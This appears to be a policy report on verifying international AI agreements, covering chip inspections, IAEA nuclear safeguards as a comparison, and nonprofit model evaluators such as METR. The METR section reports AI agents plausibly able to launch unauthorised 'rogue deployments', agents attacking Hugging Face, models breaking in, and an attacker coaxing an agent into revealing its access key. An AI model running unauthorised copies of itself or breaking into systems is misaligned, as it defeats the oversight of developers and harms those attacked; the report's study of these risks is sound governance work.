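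Even the largest of these random samples would place little burden on chip owners. In the third year of the example, inspectors would inspect 0.05 percent of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which had to replace about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. Most of the growth in work would fall on the inspectors.

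In 2023, before companies had installed most of the AI chips now in use, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be needed. If staff had to grow in proportion to the sample, a twelvefold increase in the sample would require nearly 2,800 inspectors.

The cost of inspections also depends on which specialists are hired. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Salaries for 232 people would total $19 million to $30 million a year at the inspectors' rates and at least $116 million at the engineers'. Checking serial numbers and logs does not take a machine-learning engineer, but judging whether a training record is genuine probably does, so the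 total would fall somewhere in between.

Inspectors can travel less if owners ship chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give owners abroad 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They designed this for export controls, to check whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to, but an inspector with the chip could also read its log. These sites would need secure storage and trained staff, so the program would start in a few places where the risk of smuggling is high.

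### Chips missing from the registry

Inspectors who sample chips from a registry cannot select one that is not listed. If a developer trains entirely on unlisted chips, sampling has no chance of catching the run, however many chips inspectors check.

No government has a complete list of where AI chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has license applications and export filings. These records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many are at a given site now. Only certain approved foreign data centers must keep inventories and report on them twice a year. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers or a few large distributors to small resellers around the world. American law still applies to those resellers, but checking their books usually requires a foreign government's cooperation.

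Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. The forbidden run in the table needed 200,000 chips in its first year.

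Future chips are much easier to track than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking began at those factories, unlisted chips would be a shrinking share of the total. One million unlisted chips would be 5 percent in the first year of the example and just over 1 percent in the third. But the unlisted chips would become more dangerous, because by the third year 5,600 chips would do the work of 200,000.

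Hidden chips also become harder to find as the number needed falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden capacity would fail first as compute thresholds fell. The proposals gave this search less attention than the monitoring of known sites. Two technical papers from June 2026 fit that pattern. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts undeclared compute outside its scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its methods depend on how many of the relevant chips inspectors monitor, but leaves that question to others.

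Even listed chips can go missing. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers in place of equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether machines work in addition to checking their labels, which makes each visit longer.

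Location checks are a cheap aid to inspection that is close to use. A chip answers a coded signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version. A determined smuggler might fool the check, and it does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse, but it would help inspectors decide where to go first. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

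### Combining several kinds of evidence

Shavit relied mainly on the chips' own logs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, set out what else inspectors could use. They considered activity that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and identified four things that an inspector must establish:

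- The developer really did the computing it declared.
- That computing followed the rules.
- Known data centers did no other large jobs.
- There are no hidden data centers.

Anyone trying to cheat needs only one check to fail and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false training records but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, the chance of detection is about 20 percent. Spending more to check training records would not raise that chance.

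Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence gathering. Each could in principle help with all four tasks, so combining several can compensate for a weak one. If three independent methods each found half of all hidden data centers, together they would find seven in eight.

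Features inside the chips could give the most exact account of what a chip did, but they are the hardest to secure. Whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start soon, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A training run at a large company involves many employees, while a small hidden site would have few who could report it. Employee reports, like satellite images, therefore become weaker evidence as the number of chips needed falls.

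### How soon inspections could start

Physical inspection is the most mature of the methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Relying on inspectors in this way would affect budgets, because a scheme that started before the technology was ready would need the most inspectors in its first years.

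AI chips are far from ready to support these proposals. Baker and colleagues found that individual researchers on small budgets had repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies, and that makers of fast chips tend to put speed ahead of security. Designers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a scheme that depended on new chips would have to wait for companies to buy them through their normal purchases. If the stock doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, half of all chips would have it after one year and seven-eighths after three.

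Devices attached to existing chips could be ready sooner than new features inside the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that a few months of focused work might be enough to design, build and deploy some of these devices, while new on-chip features would take several years. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), similarly allows two to five years for ideal on-chip mechanisms and months for weaker ones. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort. The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because several people worked on more than one of them.

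An inspectorate would also need an institution to run it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, almost half of the inspectors came from an international institution, and those inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones. For AI, they recommend a new body that would monitor compute continuously and send inspectors only when something looked wrong or a top-tier site was due for a routine visit.

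That arrangement needs fewer inspectors than routine visits everywhere, and it would not depend on a government making an accusation. Governments have seldom demanded special inspections of a country with a powerful ally, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings to trigger an inspection instead. They also warn that AI inspectors would have to revise their methods every 6 to 24 months as the technology changed, whereas the rules for inspecting chemical weapons have changed little since 1997.

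The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They think even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough. They would therefore let accredited private auditors do much of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid those auditors, the auditors would face the usual pressure to be lenient.

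### Trade secrets

Inspectors who can see what a chip has been doing might also learn how to copy the model. A developer could reasonably refuse inspection for that reason, and a government might refuse on its behalf. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. The paper proposes limiting data center inspections to the largest clusters.

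Shavit proposed that inspectors check training records on a computing cluster that both sides trusted, so that only the verdict would leave the building. Harack and colleagues develop the idea into a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. The developer would hand over a fingerprint of its data when it did the work. Later it would give the data itself to the center, whose machines would check that it matches the fingerprint and run the agreed tests. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a related but more limited approach, using the security features of existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

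That pilot shows that confidential testing can work when the developer cooperates. A treaty would also have to work when a government tries to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could get around today's hardware. A neutral center would also need funding before it could start checking.

### Scattered training and the shift to inference

Developers may learn to split training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume that they will, and conclude that inspection has to reach small sites as well as large ones. Shavit listed split training among the proposal's limits. It changes little for registered chips, because the sampling formula depends on the number of chips, not their location. Unlisted chips are harder to find, however, because satellites miss small sites. If split training works well, a good registry therefore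 matters more, and exempting small owners becomes riskier.

The shift from training to inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to address. Shavit's scheme looks for training runs, but a legally trained model can still do harm in use. Reinforcement learning, which developers also use to improve models, has blurred the boundary between training and use because the model spends much of the computing time producing answers. MIRI's draft treaty would limit how fast chips can exchange data, on the reasoning that large-scale training needs much more communication between chips than ordinary use does. This limit would separate conventional training from inference fairly well, but it would work less well for reinforcement learning.

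Baker and colleagues would instead account for all large-scale computing, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of a model's declared answers to confirm which model produced them, and compare a data center's power use with the total for its declared jobs. This closes much of the gap for large deployments. But it requires storing samples of users' data, and power readings are too imprecise to reveal small jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that companies already screen how customers use their models and could easily screen for forbidden kinds of AI research too, but would find it very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covered everything.

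Baker and colleagues see inspection as a way to oversee the most advanced models long enough for others to understand the new capabilities and prepare defenses. They do not expect it to hold back any particular capability forever, because the number of chips keeps growing and algorithms keep improving. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production, which Baker and colleagues describe as costly.

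## Nuclear inspections on a flat budget

Many designs for inspecting AI chips borrow from nuclear safeguards, which governments have run for more than 60 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn material from civilian nuclear programs into weapons. Since the 1980s its member governments have raised its budget by little more than inflation, while the amount of material it must check has kept growing. The agency has still kept up its visits. In Iran, however, it no longer knows where the most dangerous material is, for reasons that have little to do with money.

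### What inspectors verify

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Each country declares what it holds, and inspectors verify the declaration. They count and weigh containers of uranium and plutonium, measure how enriched the uranium is and compare the results with the plant's records, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most reactor fuel is enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons use about 90 percent.

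Between visits, cameras film storage areas and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also take samples from surfaces, because particles can reveal processing that a country never declared. They check that each plant matches the design its owner submitted.

The agency measures material in "significant quantities," each roughly enough for one bomb. One significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a month, so inspectors have a fixed standard for how recent a check must be.

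Checking declared nuclear material does not uncover a secret program. After one was discovered in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In a country with this agreement, the agency may eventually conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, as it did for 75 countries in 2024. Otherwise, its conclusion can cover only declared material.

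The IAEA has also become stricter about what counts as coverage. In 2022 it reached a conclusion for all 188 countries with agreements in force, but in 2024 it did so for only 175 of 190, because it no longer draws conclusions about countries whose 1970s agreements suspend most checks.

### More material, the same money

A rule called "zero real growth" holds the budget down by letting spending rise only with inflation. The Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, began imposing it on United Nations bodies in the 1980s, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. Governments have made occasional exceptions, such as a 2.7 percent increase in 2010.

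| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Material, in significant quantities | about 172,000 (2010) | 212,814 (2018) |
| Safeguards budget, in 2019 euros | €142.9 million (2019) | about €137 million (2023) |
| Inspectors | 276 (2018) | about 275 (2021) |
| Sites under safeguards | 1,314 (2018) | more than 1,300 (2024) |
| Checks in the field | 2,843 (2017) | more than 3,000 (2024) |
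| Days in the field | 13,612 (2018) | more than 14,000 (2023) |
| Seals verified | about 24,800 (2018) | about 27,900 (2021) |

Most of these figures come from the agency, including an IAEA brochure for 2018, a publication for 2021 and the restricted *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), which a law blog posted. Nuclear Engineering International reported the days in the field for 2023. The 2010 figure is calculated from the 24 percent growth in material that the agency reported for 2010 to 2018. The 2023 budget figure uses the inflation rate in Findlay's *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (2025), a study of the agency's future needs. The safeguards budget grew 12.5 percent between 2019 and 2023, while prices in the euro area rose 17.6 percent.

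If the budget kept pace with inflation from 2010 to 2018, the money for each unit of material fell by 19 percent, since 1 − 1/1.24 = 0.19. The loss after 2019 brings the total decline to about 23 percent, before counting any growth in material since 2018. In 2022 the IAEA estimated that it needed a 9.9 percent price adjustment to keep its budget level in real terms the next year, and governments approved 4.9 percent. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets out zero nominal growth for 2026, which leaves no allowance for inflation.

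Coverage has probably fallen by less than that. The stock has grown because spent fuel stays under safeguards indefinitely, even though more reactors closed worldwide between 2002 and 2023 (105) than started up (99). Inspectors can seal much of this fuel once and then check the seals, which takes far less time than measuring it again. The number of visits has also held up.

But a steady number of visits hides the safeguards work that the regular budget no longer covers. The agency may not use voluntary donations for inspections or inspectors' salaries, because donors can stop giving. It therefore funds inspections first from the regular budget and relies on donors for much of the rest. Findlay lists 15 kinds of safeguards work with a funding gap in 2025, including €10.3 million for instruments, €5.7 million for computer systems and €3.2 million for training. The gaps total about €35 million,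 equal to about a fifth of the €167.7 million regular safeguards budget. The agency has also frozen some safeguards posts that only the regular budget can fund. An inspectorate's equipment can age and its expertise decline for years before the number of visits falls.

### Late dues and donations

The United States and China are together responsible for 45 percent of the IAEA's regular budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Findlay attributes a cash shortage around the start of 2024 largely to their unpaid dues. The shortage ended when several governments paid what they owed and advanced money for the coming year. In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. That October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the US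 government was limiting money for two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had described their work as directly advancing American security. Members can lose their votes only when they are more than two years behind, so late payments can disrupt the budget long before that penalty applies.

Voluntary funding is even more concentrated. In 2019 the United States gave 68 percent of the €28 million that donors provided for safeguards. It also paid about a quarter of the regular budget, which brought its share of the whole safeguards program to roughly a third.

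The countries under inspection also vote on the inspectors' budget. Findlay's account points to more ordinary obstacles to raising it than capture by those countries. Developing countries have long insisted that any increase in safeguards funding come with a roughly proportionate increase in technical aid, which makes it harder to agree to pay for more inspectors.

### Stretching the same inspectors

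The IAEA has relied partly on remote monitoring. By the end of 2019 it had 1,425 cameras in operation or ready for use, and it was receiving data in Vienna from 140 facilities in 30 countries. The volume had almost tripled since 2015. Inspectors no longer had to travel to collect this data, and staff could spot a failing instrument early. But the agency needed extra resources to keep the system secure and running.

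Short-notice visits also let a small staff strengthen deterrence without many more inspections, because a country that cannot predict a visit has to expect one at any site. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can enter a site on 24 hours' notice, and sometimes on two. They made 183 such visits in 2018, up from 140 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

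The most disputed change is the "state-level concept." The agency used to plan its work by facility, based on the type of plant and the amount of material in it. It now studies the routes a country could take to obtain a weapon, sets targets for detecting each step, and divides its effort accordingly. By the end of 2019 it had such plans for 131 countries, which held 97 percent of the material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements.

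Supporters say this puts inspectors where they matter most. Officials from two member countries told GAO that it made safeguards more efficient. Iraq strongly supports their case, because a system built around declared plants had not exposed its secret program. Another country's official view was that IAEA staff could assess national factors subjectively, without clear, measurable criteria. US State Department officials replied that such criticism was often politically motivated. An American laboratory has since helped build software that plans inspections from technical targets, which reduces the room for bias. But the United States is the agency's largest donor, so the software may not reassure a government that already suspects American influence.

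The new approach may also reduce routine checks. When the total number of days is fixed, each day added in one country is taken from another. Work on the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program took 1,196 days in 2019, nearly 9 percent of the previous year's world total. The published totals show that overall effort has not dropped, but not whether low-priority countries still get enough visits to detect unexpected activity.

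### Losing access in Iran and North Korea

The agency can drop its least important checks when money is short, but a government that shuts inspectors out decides what they miss.

Iran was one of the most heavily inspected countries. In 2019 the IAEA spent €18.2 million of its regular safeguards budget there, more than in any country except Japan, and another €4.1 million from donations. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). Inspectors could still visit declared plants but lost the wider access that helps them look for secret ones. Iran also stopped sharing early designs of new facilities, which the IAEA said had significantly reduced its ability to verify the program.

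Verification in Iran stopped in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites. By the agency's last calculation, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors later visited each undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but Iran gave no report on the bombed sites. Checks stopped again after a second war began on February 28, 2026, except for a September visit to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

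By June 2026 the agency could not state the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). In November, seventeen months after the first attacks and against a one-month goal, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had never entered a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

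Inspectors call what they lost "continuity of knowledge," the unbroken record that connects the last verified measurement with the present. It lets them check a stockpile with a simple sum:

stock now = stock at the last check + material added − material removed

Seals, cameras and accounts supply the last two terms. Without them, inspectors can measure only what they find. If they returned to Iran and found 400 of the 440 kilograms, the missing 40, nearly enough for a bomb, could be under rubble or in a hidden plant. Even finding all 440 would not rule out hidden material, because Iran could have enriched more in the meantime. Inspectors would have to reconstruct what happened in their absence from records, interviews and samples, all of which depend on the cooperation of the government they are checking. Such questions can remain unresolved for a long time. The IAEA found that Iran had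 failed to declare material at three other locations, and in June 2025 it still could not determine whether that material remained outside safeguards.

North Korea has been closed to inspectors since 2009. The agency follows its program through satellite images and other outside information but applies no safeguards there and draws no conclusion. In 2019 it spent about €1.5 million of its regular budget on staying ready to return. That spending provides no coverage now, but without it the agency would need time to rebuild its skills if North Korea reopened, and the gap in its knowledge would grow.

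### The nuclear comparison for AI

Proposals for AI agreements include counterparts to many of these methods. A chip registry is like a declaration of nuclear material, and logs inside chips are like cameras and seals. Repeating part of a training run is like measuring a container instead of trusting its label, and a visit triggered by an unusual reading is like short-notice access.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined three types of nuclear agreement and argued that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips should be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include developing ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early that governments could expand quickly when they had the political will.

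The IAEA's experience supports starting early. The Additional Protocol was approved six years after the discovery in Iraq, and by the end of 2024 only 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. AI inspectors would not have decades to adapt, because their methods may be out of date within two years.

A chip inspectorate would also cost more than its inspectors' salaries. The IAEA spent about €163 million on safeguards in 2019, including donations, or about €600,000 for each of its 269 inspectors. At that rate, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate would cost about €140 million a year.

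The physical comparison is weaker. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, so inspectors can use the same threshold for decades, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Uranium leaves traces on surfaces, while a finished training run leaves no such residue in the building. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a developer can copy a model's weights and still have the original.

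That last difference would matter if inspectors lost access for a time. If chips kept tamper-resistant logs during the gap, inspectors might recover a better record of what the machines had done than the IAEA can hope for in Iran. But the logs would not show where copies of the resulting model had gone.

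## Donation-funded evaluators of AI models

Nonprofits that test AI models rely on donors, who can stop giving, and on developers, who can refuse to share a model before release. By contrast, governments owe the International Atomic Energy Agency its dues even when they pay late, and treaties give its inspectors a right of entry. The best documented of these nonprofits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its income has grown quickly since 2024, but money does not remove most of the limits it still faces.

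### METR from 2022 to 2026

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop tests of AI models. She started alone at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and the project became a separate organization, METR, in December 2023. It had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in March 2024. The group first tested whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and spread copies of itself across the internet. It gave models every advantage it could, including better instructions, useful tools and extra training. The models still did badly, so METR was fairly confident that slightly stronger ones would fail too.

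Many people took those early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits. METR rejected that label and called them informal pilots or research collaborations. It worked under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions they had. METR wanted formal arrangements and guaranteed access, but at that point it had neither with any company.

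METR's work has since moved from single models toward whole companies. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so a test just before release can come too late. From October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so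 that judgment would soon need rechecking.

METR then began investigating incidents. In August 2026 it reported on how OpenAI's agents had attacked the site Hugging Face, and Anthropic said it was planning an independent METR review of break-ins by its own models.

### Whose models METR has tested

The table lists the developers whose models METR assessed and some large ones missing from its published accounts.

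| Period | Assessed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI (GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude) | Google, Meta, Chinese developers |
| 2024 | OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1-preview), Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Google, Meta, Chinese developers |
| 2025 | OpenAI (including GPT-5), Anthropic (including Claude Opus 4), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), xAI (Grok 4), Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2 Thinking) | Meta, Amazon, Mistral |
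| December 2025 to November 2026 | OpenAI (including GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic (including Claude Opus 5.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro and internal models), Meta (internal models) | xAI, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers |

The 2025 row looks the broadest, but much of its coverage is shallow. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so METR could measure their abilities without the companies' help. Such tests don't show how a company monitors its agents or what it is building next. Amazon only partly belongs in the last column, because METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, among other companies.

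The deeper work has gone mostly to two companies. Between January and early November 2026, METR published at least ten assessments of companies, their safeguards or their unreleased models, most of them listed in its *Updates*. Six covered only Anthropic, three covered only OpenAI, and one was the joint study of four companies. METR can review a risk report only if a company writes one, and can test a monitoring system only if the company gives it access. Coverage therefore depends on developers' willingness to take part, which may have little to do with where the danger is greatest.

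### Money, staff and the rising cost of a test

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, as CNBC (2026) reported. The amount METR can spend each year has probably grown less than these figures suggest, because donors often pay commitments over several years. Spread over three years, $71 million would come to about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times the 2024 total.

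That should still be enough for the work METR had planned. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes three main lines of work (assessing risk, measuring capabilities and studying how to monitor AI agents), each of which METR thought could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. At a combined $15 million a year, the commitments would last more than four years.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than that money would allow. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in autumn 2026, compared with 20 in March 2024. It has invested heavily in hiring, but AI companies compete for the same people.

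Each test also costs more as models improve. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon," the length of software task that an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*, and recent progress may have been faster. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. On the long-run trend, a set of tasks that was just hard enough would need to be eight times as long after 21 months:

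8 hours × 2^(21/7) = 64 hours

Someone has to write the longer tasks, and contractors have to work through them to establish how long they take. By February 2026, the best models could do almost all of even an expanded set, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter. Part of any new funding therefore goes toward keeping an existing measurement usable.

### What METR refuses, and what it still accepts

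METR takes no payment from AI companies, and was not paid for the OpenAI investigation. It also refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

METR is funded by donations but still depends on AI companies' goodwill. Developers give it large amounts of free use of their models, along with early access to models that nobody else can test. METR disclosed that this arrangement can "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies," according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In March 2026, thieves used about $600,000 of METR's free credits in three weeks, and METR took a while to notice, partly because its ordinary tests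 use so much. A developer could legally withdraw such credits or early access.

A company can also influence what METR publishes. For the GPT-5 report in August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, which had not been a condition for its other published reports. METR's Lucas Sato listed the removed material, which included details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the removals did not change the conclusions or the tone. That is plausible, but readers had to take METR's word for it. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text for confidential information. This is better than a right of approval, but hard to enforce.

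Other evaluators have different policies on payment from developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment but never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers may point out confidential information in its drafts but may not remove unfavorable findings. Apollo Research argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries.

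The practical case for evaluators accepting payment is that donations are unreliable. An article in Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposed that the leading developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic has also said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would stop any one company from punishing an evaluator by canceling its contract. It would not protect evaluators if the companies collectively chose who received the money, and each developer would still control evaluators' access.

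### Four business days for GPT-6 Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organizations, has tried to set terms that its members can hold up to developers. Its standard, AEF-1, lists minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. SecureBio and METR staff both helped to write it. As SecureBio applies it, the evaluator should:

- get the access and resources it needs, with the model as close as possible to the version the public will use;
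- disclose payments and other conflicts of interest;
- choose its own methods and control its own conclusions;
- publish enough about the test conditions, including the dates of access, for readers to interpret the results;
- withhold information that is dangerous or legitimately confidential.

An independent evaluation under the AEF-1 standard often needs at least 20 business days, according to NPR. Evaluators adopt the standard voluntarily and it does not bind developers, so its main effect is to make a shortfall in time visible.

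SecureBio disclosed, for example, that it had less time than agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The two had agreed on five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. It then got only four, a fifth of what the standard describes as often necessary. The window was this short even though OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

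SecureBio's earlier work illustrates what evaluators leave out when they are short of time. It had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and completed four tests of biological knowledge, two sets of longer laboratory and design tasks, and about 22 hours of conversation between the model and three specialists. SecureBio (2026) acknowledged that it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals, and it remained uncertain whether the safeguards would hold. It tested the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after a limited release. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, whereas the best performers refuse over 90 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Such a finding would be more useful before release, when the developer can still act on it without withdrawing the model.

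Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, so even an evaluator that starts immediately has at most half the time that AEF-1 describes. Kasten expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

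More money would not have given SecureBio a fifth day of testing. The case of the UK AI Security Institute, the largest public evaluator, also suggests that funding does not guarantee access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that the weakness was fixed. Three years earlier, METR's predecessor had no access to the final version of GPT-4 either.

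A larger staff can run more tests at once, and an evaluator with spare people can start on a day's notice. But some tests have to be run in sequence because each is designed around something odd in the previous results, so ten people would not finish them ten times as fast.

### Attacks on METR

The more access an evaluator gets, the more confidential information it has to protect. Volunteer projects such as AI Lab Watch, which graded companies on public information, held no confidential data. METR holds unpublished test results, login credentials for unreleased models and sometimes details of how companies train them.

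In March 2026, an attacker stole an access key through a researcher's own cloud server. The researcher, who had no access to sensitive material, was running AI agents there behind an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. The attacker found it, got one of the agents to reveal its access key and used the key for three weeks. METR (2026) explained that strange error messages were normal during its large tests, that its dashboard did not show everyone the requests the developer had rejected, and that its free credits had no spending limit. The key worked only for public models.

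In May, attackers targeted METR, using AI agents to look for weak points, trying stolen passwords and sending deceptive messages to staff. METR was told that their motive seemed to be financial and that they may have wanted access to the most advanced models. During the same weeks, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its database from a public website, and the database contained some results from non-public models that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had also probed that entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or reached private data.

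METR had described its protections publicly in February, and they were substantial for an organization of its size. They included hardware-based logins, a list of approved devices and barriers that kept researchers from seeing results they were not cleared to see. Both failures happened where someone wanted to run an experiment or show data to the public. After the May attack, METR shut off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has since hired a security lead, planned further security hires and bought more help from outside consultants.

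Security is a fixed cost that falls hardest on small evaluators. If adequate security takes four full-time people, they would make up 8 percent of a staff of 50 but 40 percent of a staff of 10. Developers have good reason to demand this protection before they share anything sensitive, which will tend to concentrate deep access in the few nonprofits that can afford it.

### The pause in outside hacking tests

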